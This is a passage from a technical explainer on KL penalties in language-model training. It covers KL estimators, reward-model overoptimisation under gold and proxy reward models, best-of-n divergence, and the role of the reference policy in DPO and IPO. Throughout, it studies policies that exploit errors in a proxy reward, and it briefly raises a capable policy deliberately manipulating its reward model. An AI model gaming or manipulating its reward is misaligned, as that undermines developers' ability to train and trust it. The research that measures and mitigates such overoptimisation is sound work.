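Tang and Munos then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 7,500 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, with a reward for matching the correct answer. At β = 0.001, k3 as a loss and the correct gradient produced similar rewards for a given divergence. They suggest that the policy stayed so close to the reference that the direction of the KL hardly mattered. The difference was large when they trained the 8B model to imitate a 70B model by minimising the divergence between them. Using k3 as a loss made little progress, while the correct token-level gradient steadily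 reduced the divergence, and the gradient for whole responses reduced it faster.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on 7,300 mathematics prompts, with β = 0.5 and fresh samples for every update. With k1 as a loss, the smaller model's training curves were almost indistinguishable from those with no penalty. The larger model ended up further from the reference than it did with no penalty, apparently because of the added noise. Using k2 as a loss kept both models closer to the reference than k3 did, with steadier rewards.

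On mathematics benchmarks, the 7B model averaged 41.4% after training with no penalty, 41.8% with k1 as a loss, 31.4% with k3 and 29.6% with k2. Liu and colleagues recommend k2 because it regularises more firmly, but that firmer regularisation lowered scores here, where an answer key supplied the reward. Equal values of β did not produce equal divergences, so the comparison does not show which estimator is better at a given distance from the reference.

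Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, varied β from 0.05 to 1 while training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH. k3 in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every value. k1 in the reward and k3 as a loss were both stable, and k1 did better. At β = 0.05, its relative advantage was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama. A larger β lowered performance for both methods. Using k3 in both the reward and the loss, which restores the missing half of the gradient, also beat using it as a loss alone. Shah and colleagues could not explain why the correct gradient led to better answers. Like the experiments of Liu and colleagues, theirs used verifiable rewards, so they provide little evidence about protection against a flawed reward model.

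### Samples from an older policy

The formulas so far assume that the current policy produced the samples. To save time, developers usually generate a large batch of responses and update the model several times on it. After the first update, the samples come from an older copy, π_old. The remedy is importance weighting, which multiplies each token's term by

w = π(y_t|x, y_<t) / π_old(y_t|x, y_<t).

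Suppose that in the two-token example the older copy gave A and B probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Averaging k3 over samples from the older copy gives 0.36 instead of 0.51. Weighting the samples by 0.67 for A and 2 for B brings the average back to 0.51.

PPO already applies such a weight to the reward, so a penalty inside the reward inherits it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, point out that GRPO's separate KL term lacks it, and they propose w · k3 as the corrected loss. If the software also differentiates the weight, the correction repairs the token-level gradient as well:

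∇(w · k3) = w · ∇k3 + w · k3 · ∇log π.

By the product rule, differentiating w · k3 gives two terms, and both are needed even with fresh samples, where w equals 1. In the example they sum to the true gradient, 0.400 + 0.149 = 0.549. If the software treats w as a constant, the loss corrects for the older samples but still has the gradient of the forward KL.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open model, reports training with w · k3. It attributes instability under plain k3 to unbounded gradients on tokens that had become much less likely than under the reference. It also reports that a weak penalty, or none, could work better for mathematics. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with their method and reached 52% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, against a best score of 41% for GRPO. Their method also changed how the algorithm limits large updates and periodically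 replaced the reference, so the weight alone may not explain the gain.

A weight on each token corrects the choice of that token but not the text before it, which also came from the older policy. Correcting for the whole response requires multiplying all the token weights, and Shah and colleagues note that the product becomes very noisy in long responses. In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) prove that, for a broad class of methods, the optimal policy remains a stable end point of training only if the method either weights whole responses or combines a KL penalty with a suitable baseline. The baseline is a quantity subtracted from the reward, and the group average can supply it.

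### Comparing values of β

Two papers that report the same β may have applied very different penalties. The earlier example with three responses shows how much this can matter. With the true KL penalty and β = 2, the optimal policy gave the mis-scored response a probability of 0.10. If the penalty is the forward KL, which is what k3 as a loss imposes on a single choice, Tang and Munos give the optimal policy as

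π(y|x) = β · π_ref(y|x) / (λ − r(x, y)),

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. With the same scores, reference and β, the mis-scored response now gets a probability of 0.60. Holding it to 0.10 would take a β of nearly 5.

Rescaling the reward can also change the effective strength of the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues describe how GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group but leaves the KL term as it is. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the standard deviation is 0.5 on a prompt the model solves half the time and 0.3 on one it solves 10% of the time. Relative to the original reward, a nominal β of 0.04 therefore acts like 0.02 on the easier prompt and 0.012 on the harder one. The version of GRPO in *DeepSeek-V3.2* subtracts the group average without dividing by the standard deviation, so β keeps its nominal value.

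The KL term that β weights sometimes measures distance from a policy other than the usual reference. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a GRPO baseline with β = 0.04 whose KL term measures distance from the policy that generated the current batch, as PPO's adaptive penalty does.

*What Broke &amp; Why* advises developers to report which estimator they use and where they apply it. It adds that the same recipe gives different results in different libraries because they average the loss differently. The measured divergence from the reference is better than β for comparing two papers, provided that both estimate it the same way and on responses of similar length.

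## How true reward changes as the policy leaves the reference

Researchers can plot true reward against the estimated divergence to see where the policy starts to get worse. True reward is hard to measure, however, because people would have to judge a great many responses at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model instead of people. They treated its score, the gold reward, as the true reward, and trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels. Many later studies of overoptimisation use the same design.

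### Gold and proxy reward models

The gold model was the six-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. A policy generated pairs of responses, and the gold model labelled the one it scored higher as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept another 10,000 for validation. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and scored its responses with both the proxy and the gold model. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), researchers generally make the gold model much larger than the proxies to mimic how human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

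The experiments used two optimisation methods, PPO and best-of-n sampling. Most PPO runs had no KL penalty. Best-of-n sampling leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It draws n responses from the initial policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, so a larger n means stronger optimisation.

The paper's appendix gives example answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small proxy reward model, the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", which had a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and had a proxy reward of 0.90 but a gold reward of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had a proxy reward of 0.95 and a gold reward of 0.55, so even the gold model scored a wrong answer above the correct one. Results for single questions are erratic, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

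### The two curves

Let d be the square root of KL(π‖π_ref), where the reference is the policy before optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that two formulas fit the gain in gold reward:

Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d · (a − b · d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

The paper's coefficients, α and β, differ between the two methods. A larger α means that early optimisation brings more gold reward, and a larger β means that the gain turns into a loss sooner.

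The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where its slope, a − 2bd, is zero and the gold reward is a²/(4b). With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is a gold reward of 1.25 at d = 2.5, or a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. At twice that d, which is four times the KL, the gain has fallen to zero. The table compares this curve with one for a better reward model, with b = 0.1.

| KL (nats) | Approximate n | Gold reward, b = 0.2 | Gold reward, b = 0.1 |
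|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 150 | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 | 1.88 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 1.20 | 2.10 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0.80 | 2.40 |
| 25 | 200 billion | 0.00 | 2.50 |

Halving b doubles the height of the peak and quadruples the KL at which it occurs. With the better reward model, nobody could draw enough samples to reach the peak, so best-of-n sampling would never overoptimise in practice.

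The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gold reward is b · d. The exponential makes the peak's position very sensitive to b. With a = 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 nats to 20 nats and raises the gold reward there from 1.36 to 1.79.

Gao and colleagues chose both formulas for their fit to the data, without deriving them from theory. They chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning formula cannot be right very close to the reference, because its slope there is infinite. However, the finite-slope alternatives they tried extrapolated less well or needed an extra coefficient. Proxy reward kept rising roughly in proportion to d, but they found no formula that predicted it well.

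The square root has a theoretical explanation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, assume that the true rewards of the reference's responses are normally distributed with standard deviation s. For a policy at a KL divergence of K from the reference, a standard inequality limits the gain in average true reward to K/t + t·s²/2 for every positive t. This limit is lowest at t = √(2K)/s, where it equals s · √(2K). A policy 8 nats from the reference can therefore gain at most 4 standard deviations, however accurate its reward model.

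Gao and colleagues relate the coefficients to two kinds of reward error. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting responses with a high proxy reward then selects partly for noise. If the noise varies as much as the gold reward, half of every gain in proxy reward is a gain in gold reward. Such noise lowers a, but the gold reward would still rise. They attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to errors on responses unlike the reward model's training data, which they associate with b. A reader of leogao's post *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, which announced the paper, doubted that the effects separate so neatly. The reply defended the case of simple noise but conceded that the rest was "a bit blurry".

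### The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling

Researchers can calculate the divergence of best-of-n sampling without estimating it from log ratios. Let v be the fraction of the reference's responses that score below a given response. That response wins if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability v^(n−1), and any of the n draws can be the winner. The density ratio is therefore n · v^(n−1). Averaging its logarithm over the winning responses gives log n + (n − 1) · E[log v], and since E[log v] is −1/n for the winners,

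KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This is 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

The calculation assumes that the draws are all different and have different scores. A real model can produce the same response twice, which leaves fewer distinct responses to choose from. Suppose the reference produces only two responses, each half the time. Best-of-4 sampling picks the better one with probability 15/16, so the divergence is 0.46 nats, compared with the formula's 0.64. At n = 100 the formula gives 3.6 nats, but the true divergence is 0.69, the most that two equally likely responses allow.

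*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the standard formula for the KL divergence between the best-of-n policy and the reference, log n − (n − 1)/n, is an upper bound. A response's density ratio cannot exceed 1/π_ref(y|x) for any n. The formula is accurate when every response is very improbable, as long responses usually are, but it overstates the divergence when the model samples the same short answers repeatedly.

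### Reward-model size, data and policy size

As the proxy reward model grew, b fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a hardly changed, so one value fit every proxy. With a larger proxy, the policy could therefore move further from the reference before its gold reward began to fall.

More comparison data also raised the gold reward, but the coefficients followed a less regular pattern. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times instead of once only lowered the validation loss from 0.686 to 0.684, compared with 0.693 for guessing. One pass over 8,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.655 and clearly improved the gold reward.

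Gao and colleagues also compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimisation. They had expected it to exploit the reward model faster, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. They tested only these two sizes.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach a given reward, about ten times as much according to Lambert's lecture slides. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a poor way to compare optimisation across methods, because some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting the proxy or gold reward. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

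The curve also gives a prediction about replacing the reward model during training. Suppose that developers divide a distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each one. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the total gold reward is

k · (d/k) · (a − b · log(d/k)) = d · (a − b · log d + b · log k).

Retraining therefore adds b · d · log k. Going from one stage to two adds as much as going from two to four, so each extra reward model contributes less than the one before. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation but brings diminishing gains. Gao and colleagues did not test the formula, and it cannot hold for very large k because it implies that reward grows without limit.

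### A KL penalty compared with early stopping

In one set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty while keeping the policy and the proxy at 1.2 billion parameters each. The penalised and unpenalised runs had the same gold reward at the same KL divergence, so the penalty did not steer the policy towards better responses. A larger penalty only made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same curve, which developers could have reached by stopping an unpenalised run early.

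At the same divergence, penalised policies earned more proxy reward than unpenalised ones. This fits the theory, because π* has the highest proxy reward available at its divergence from the reference. The penalised policies' gold reward was no higher, so the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. Gao and colleagues therefore left the penalty out of their other experiments.

Gao and colleagues trust this finding less than their others, warning that it could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. One reply under leogao's post repeats the warning, though another mentions seeing the same behaviour in other environments. One suggested cause of the wider gap is that penalised runs take many more steps to reach a given KL divergence and that something goes wrong in those steps. Gao and colleagues could not explain why PPO's own limit on each update, which also slows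 the growth of the KL divergence, seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty.

In a textbook chapter, Lambert states the opposite, that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL distance, but offers no experiment to support it. The measured result is better evidence, although it comes from a single setting. The penalty can still help by stopping the policy near the peak, before true reward declines, but developers must find the right β and cannot do so from proxy reward alone.

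Gao and colleagues list other reasons for caution. All the main experiments used InstructGPT's prompts, although results on a web-based question-answering task looked similar. Because the gold and proxy models are both reward models, they may share errors, which would make the proxies look more reliable than they would if compared with people's judgements. The experiments also leave out any difference between what labellers choose and what people want. A more capable policy might deliberately manipulate the reward model, and the trends might then no longer hold.

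### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO and similar methods overoptimise. This was not obvious beforehand, because these methods fit the policy directly to preference pairs, without training a separate reward model or, in their standard form, drawing new responses during training.

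They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They compared DPO with two variants, IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss, and SLiC, which uses a hinge loss. For each method they tried seven values of the regularisation strength β. In place of gold reward, they used the models' win rate against the human-written summaries in the dataset, as judged by GPT-4.

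For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With a weak constraint, the models often did best a quarter of the way through the usual single pass over the data. After that, their summaries got worse while the divergence continued to rise, even though training had not repeated any pair.

Model size mattered more than policy size had in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The 1B model moved furthest from the reference and began to overoptimise almost at once, while the 6.9B model was less prone to it. IPO generally stayed closer to the reference at the same β, and with the largest model it showed little or no overoptimisation. Size may have mattered more here because, in DPO-type methods, one model is both the policy and the implied reward model, so enlarging it improves both.

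The reinforcement-learning curve from 2022 fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in √KL, the form of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate as √KL grows, without showing which formula is right. Rafailov and colleagues saw the same pattern with DPO and SLiC on a newer model, Gemma 2 2B, and a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness.

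Within each model size, neither the loss nor the accuracy with which the policy's implied reward ranked held-out pairs predicted the win rate. Correcting for length did not remove the overoptimisation, so a preference for long summaries did not fully explain it. The probability of preferred responses often falls during DPO training because of the structure of its loss, but this fall did not reliably indicate overoptimisation, since the win rate at first improved as the probability fell.

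### Where the policy goes, not only how far

Later work suggests that gold reward depends on the direction in which the policy moves, as well as on the KL divergence. If it depended only on the KL divergence, no regulariser could do better than stop the policy where gold reward peaks. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, examined whether a response resembled the reward model's training data. They called a token unsupported if it would essentially never follow the preceding text in that data, and a response unsupported if it contained any such token.

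Responses written during training were each paired with the initial model's response to the same prompt. The proxy agreed with the gold model on which was better 75.91% of the time for supported responses, but 58.10% of the time for unsupported ones, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Unsupported responses also became more common as training went on.

Behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO) uses this distinction. It adds a second output to the reward model that predicts the next token in the reward model's training data. During PPO, BSPO assigns the lowest possible value to unsupported tokens and leaves the values of supported tokens unchanged. By contrast, a KL penalty discourages responses that the reference rarely produces, even if the reward model can score them accurately.

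Dai and colleagues tested this on a seven-billion-parameter policy, with a gold model based on Llama 3 8B and proxies of 0.8, 1.1 and 2.7 billion parameters. Under BSPO, gold reward rose throughout training with all three proxies, while most of the alternative methods overoptimised. With a KL penalty, gold reward rose steadily only near the initial policy, whichever coefficient they used, whereas with BSPO it kept rising at larger divergences. The 2022 curves therefore do not set a universal limit on what a policy can gain at a given divergence. Closeness to the reference is an imperfect guide to where the reward model is reliable, a problem that the theory of coverage addresses.

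One of the alternatives was constrained PPO, which Moskovitz and colleagues proposed in 2023. Developers first find, by experiment, the proxy reward beyond which a reward model stops being useful. Training then keeps the proxy reward from passing that threshold while minimising the KL divergence. In Dai and colleagues' runs, the constraint held the proxy reward near its threshold, but the gold reward kept changing. Training was also less stable, because the method adjusts the strength of its constraint during training. Dai and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, however, and a more carefully tuned threshold might have done better.

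### Unreliable labels

Both BSPO and the KL penalty assume a reasonably good starting point. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) studied what happens when the supervisors make mistakes at every stage. A small model wrote the demonstrations for a larger model's supervised fine-tuning. A classifier built from the same small model then chose the preferred responses for several rounds of DPO. The models ranged from 2 to 70 billion parameters, and the tasks were school mathematics, database code and safe instruction-following.

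The experiments on mathematics problems varied β with three sources of preference labels: the unreliable classifier, an oracle that knew the correct answers, and an even mixture of the two. With the oracle, smaller values of β consistently gave better results, and the most accurate policies had moved furthest from the reference. With the unreliable labels, small values led to overoptimisation and made the policy worse than its starting point. Only a suitably large β improved the policy, and only slightly.

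A strong penalty could not solve the problem because the reference was faulty. The model had learned some of the small model's mistakes during supervised fine-tuning, and correcting them required a large change in the policy. A small β allowed that change but also let the policy learn the errors in the labels, while a large β prevented both. DPO with oracle labels did improve on the same reference, so the faulty reference alone does not explain the failure.

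Ye and colleagues obtained better results by using the comparisons to repair the demonstrations. Their method, iterative label refinement, has the unreliable judge choose between each original demonstration and an alternative written by the model. It replaces the demonstrations that lose and repeats supervised fine-tuning on the revised set. The models moved further from the initial SFT model than DPO could safely take them, and they outperformed DPO on several tasks. The method also did better when people working under time pressure supplied the demonstrations and comparisons for a 70B model. The harm therefore came from optimising hard against bad labels, not from large departures from the reference in themselves.

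### Newer models

Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-reward design in September 2026 with much stronger models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama 3.3 supplied the gold rewards, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached with n up to 8,192.

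The peak in true reward grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This fills a gap left in 2022, when Gao and colleagues found no clear law for the amount of data. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. The evidence that gains grow very slowly with data is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6.

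The theory also suggests how far a policy should move from the reference. A dataset of M comparisons contains at most 2M different responses, and the best of that many normally distributed rewards lies about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the average. A KL divergence of K nats allows a gain of at most √(2K) standard deviations. The two limits match when K is close to the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, so ten times as much data supports only about 2.3 more nats of divergence. Both limits assume the best possible use of the data, so they explain why gains level off but not why the gold reward falls when a flawed reward model misdirects the policy.

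Aouad and colleagues got similar results when they replaced best-of-n sampling with an approximation of π*, the optimum under a KL penalty. They built the approximation by reweighting 8,192 sampled responses per prompt, so it cannot produce a response outside the sample or move more than 9 nats from the reference. They did not train a policy by reinforcement learning, and they list doing so and using human preferences as the next tests. For newer models, their work supports the square-root growth found in 2022, but it does not test the reinforcement-learning curve or the finding that a KL penalty acts like early stopping.

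## What the reference does inside direct preference optimisation

DPO's loss comes from the same KL-penalised objective as RLHF, with a reference policy and a coefficient β. But DPO training never computes the KL divergence of the policy from the reference. The loss uses the reference only in the density ratios of the responses in the preference pairs, so the reference controls the policy less tightly than a KL penalty does.

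### From the optimal policy to a loss

The derivation in *Direct Preference Optimization* starts from the formula for the optimal policy, π* = π_ref · exp(r/β) / Z(x). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so β · log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels. This removes the sum over all possible responses that made π* so hard to compute. Putting the trained policy π in place of π* gives the DPO loss for one pair:

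loss = −log σ(m), where m = β · (log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

The quantity β · log(π/π_ref) is the policy's implicit reward, and m is the preferred response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. At the start of training π equals π_ref, so the margin m is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one. The difference in log ratios is log 4, or 1.39. At β = 1 the implicit rewards give the preferred response an 80% chance of winning, and the loss is 0.22. At β = 0.1 the chance is only 53%, and the loss is 0.63.

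Writing the reward this way loses no generality if the policy can represent any distribution. *Direct Preference Optimization* proves that any reward can be put in the form β · log(π/π_ref) by adding a constant for each prompt, which changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy. DPO and RLHF then have the same solution. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, object that this equivalence requires the implicit reward to be accurate for every possible response. Supervised learning can at best make it accurate on average, over responses like those in the data.

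### What β does in the gradient

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

−β · σ(−m) · [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)].

A training step moves against the gradient, so it raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front, β · σ(−m), sets the strength of this update. It is large when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks as the margin m grows. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, stress that β appears only in this factor and so cannot change the direction in which a pair moves the policy.

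| Difference in log ratios | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.045 | 0.134 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.003 |
| 50 | 0.0007 | almost 0 |

A larger β makes the gradient from each preference pair larger at first but also makes it shrink sooner, which keeps the policy closer to the reference. However, this gradient never reverses direction. Under a KL penalty, once the policy has moved past the optimum, moving further increases the penalty more than the reward, so the gradient pulls the policy back.

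In DPO, training on a pair can reduce its difference in log ratios only if its labels disagree. If a fraction p of annotators prefer response a to response b, the average gradient is zero when σ(m) = p, that is, when the difference in log ratios is log[p/(1 − p)] / β. With p = 0.8, this is 13.9 at β = 0.1 and 2.8 at β = 0.5, so here β sets a definite stopping point for the pair. Across a whole dataset, β also affects how much each pair contributes, so changing β can change the direction of the combined update even when it doesn't change the direction of any single pair's update.

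### Near-certain preferences

The stopping point goes to infinity as p, the probability that a is preferred to b, approaches 1. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, conclude that the effect of the KL term weakens as preferences become more certain. If a always beats b, the Bradley-Terry model requires an infinite difference in reward, and the optimal policy never produces b for any value of β.

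Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses the probability of winning as the reward, instead of the log odds. This reward cannot exceed 1, so the KL penalty keeps its effect. The loss for each pair is proportional to the squared gap between the difference in the two responses' log ratios and a target of 1/(2β), so training reduces the difference when it exceeds the target.

To see the contrast, suppose that a and b are the only possible responses and the reference gives each a probability of 0.5. The table shows the optimal probability of a.

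| Chance that a beats b | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 10 | IPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

The two methods measure reward on different scales, so the same β does not constrain them equally. A large β keeps DPO near the reference policy only while there is some doubt about which response is better.

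A dataset can easily make annotators look unanimous about a close call, though they rarely are. A pair with one label always has an observed p of 1, and even if 80% of people prefer a, three independent labels will all agree 52% of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained small policies on three responses, comparing each pair once. Response a beat b and c, and b beat c. The policies trained with DPO ended up always choosing a at every β they tried, while those trained with IPO stayed near the reference when β was large.

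"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" suggests that RLHF overfits less than DPO because its reward model underfits. When one response is always preferred to another, fitting the data exactly requires an infinite difference in reward. A trained reward model gives a finite difference, so the KL penalty can still limit the policy. DPO has no separate reward model and therefore loses this accidental protection.

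DPO on a language model stops well short of the extreme solution, partly because developers use small learning rates and train briefly. In *SynPO*, Dang, Ye and colleagues (2025) note that the original DPO experiments used a learning rate of 0.000001, a twentieth of a typical rate for supervised fine-tuning. They argue that the small learning rate does more than the loss to keep the model near its starting point. In their own DPO runs, the model first improved on the SFT model and then fell below it as training continued.

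### What the loss leaves open

Even with well-behaved labels, the DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log ratios. Liu and colleagues give an example with no prompt and three responses, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The dataset contains one comparison, in which a beat b.

Because the reference assigns a and b equal probability, the loss is log(1 + [π(b)/π(a)]^β). It is zero whenever π(b) = 0 and π(a) is positive. The rest of the probability can go to c, which does not appear in the data.

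| Policy: a, b, c | DPO loss | KL from reference | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 (reference) | 0.69 | 0 | 0.68 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.82, 0, 0.18 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 0.50, 0, 0.50 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 0.01, 0, 0.99 | 0 | 2.23 | 0.01 |

The last four policies are equally good solutions for DPO, and two of them are worse than the reference. A KL penalty computed on the policy's own samples would distinguish between them. Among policies that never produce b, the divergence is lowest when a and c keep their original proportions, with probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18. Giving c half the probability increases the divergence, because the average over the policy's samples then includes c's density ratio of 5.

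IPO does not solve this problem. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls the ratio of the two responses' probabilities but not how far either is from its reference probability. At β = 0.5, IPO makes response *a* about 2.7 times as likely as response *b*. Probabilities of 0.66 for *a*, 0.24 for *b* and 0.10 for a third response fit that ratio, but so do 0.27, 0.10 and 0.63. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their loss has infinitely many solutions when a third response never appears in the data.

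Training does not necessarily reach a bad solution just because the loss permits it. If a, b and c had independent logits, each DPO step would raise a's logit, lower b's by the same amount and leave c's unchanged. The probability of c would fall, and training would move towards always choosing a. But a language model computes its probabilities from shared parameters, so training on a and b also changes c, and the loss does not correct that change.

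RLHF guarantees a limit on the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference, but DPO does not. If the learned reward always lies between −R and R, no policy's expected reward can exceed the reference's by more than 2R, so this divergence is at most 2R/β. Song and colleagues prove that a DPO policy can have an accurate implicit reward on every response the reference produces and still have an infinite divergence, because it puts some probability on a response the reference never produces. For a real language model the divergence is finite, but it can be very large.

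Song and colleagues then added the missing penalty in HyPO, which combines the DPO loss with a KL term estimated from the policy's own samples. HyPO needs no reward model or new labels, but it must generate text during training. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the extra term cut the divergence from 44.9 to 27.1 nats and raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.4%. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the divergence fell from 69.0 to 49.0 nats and the win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5%. The β inside DPO had let these policies move further from the reference than was useful.

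### Why preferred responses become less likely

DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred responses as well as the rejected ones. The loss still decreases because the probability of the rejected responses falls more. Researchers have offered several explanations, which are largely compatible.

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, blame the loss itself, which they call underdetermined. Multiplying the probabilities of both responses in a pair by the same factor leaves it unchanged, so once both have fallen, nothing raises them again. They split the loss into one part that uses the labels and another that does not. For a single pair the split is

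−log σ(m) = −m/2 + ½ · [−log σ(m) − log σ(−m)].

The first term pushes the margin m up with constant force. The second acts as a regulariser because it is lowest at m = 0, where the two responses have the same relative probabilities as under the reference. Its pull towards zero grows with the margin but is always weaker than the push, so no finite margin minimises the loss for a pair with one certain label.

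If the second term covered every possible pair of responses, only the reference policy would minimise it. But training computes it on the labelled pairs alone, so it ties each preferred response to its rejected partner and to few other responses. Guo and colleagues prove that using the full term would fix the problem, provided that an optimal policy exists. All unlabelled responses would then share one density ratio, with winning responses above it and losing ones below. In the example with a, b and c, the policy that splits its probability between a and c has a density ratio of 5 for c but only 1.1 for a, so the full term would rule it out. Their practical method approximates the full term by treating all unlabelled responses as a single response with whatever probability the labelled ones leave over.

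Underdetermination explains how preferred responses can lose probability, but not why this happens so often. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) examined the similarity of the paired responses as a possible cause. Each training run used a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and one-token answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, on average over ten prompts, and "Yes" gained much of the lost probability. Because each run used one prompt and one-token answers, neither conflicting examples nor long responses can explain the fall. It also occurred in models that had not first had supervised fine-tuning.

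DPO can make the preferred token less likely because of how a model computes logits. The model represents the text so far as a vector, and each token's logit is the inner product of this vector with the token's own vector. A DPO step moves the text's vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose the preferred token "No" has the vector (2, 0), the rejected token "Never" has (2, 1) and a third token, "Yes", has (−2, −1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0, −1), because the part they share, their negative meaning, cancels out. A step of (0, −1) leaves the logit of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 1 and raises that of "Yes" by 1. The loss improves, but "No" loses probability if "Yes" was more likely than "Never".

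For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the vectors the model computes for the tokens in each response. They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by this score and trained on groups of 512 pairs. The probability of the preferred responses fell more in groups with higher scores, and it rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a cause, did not predict the fall.

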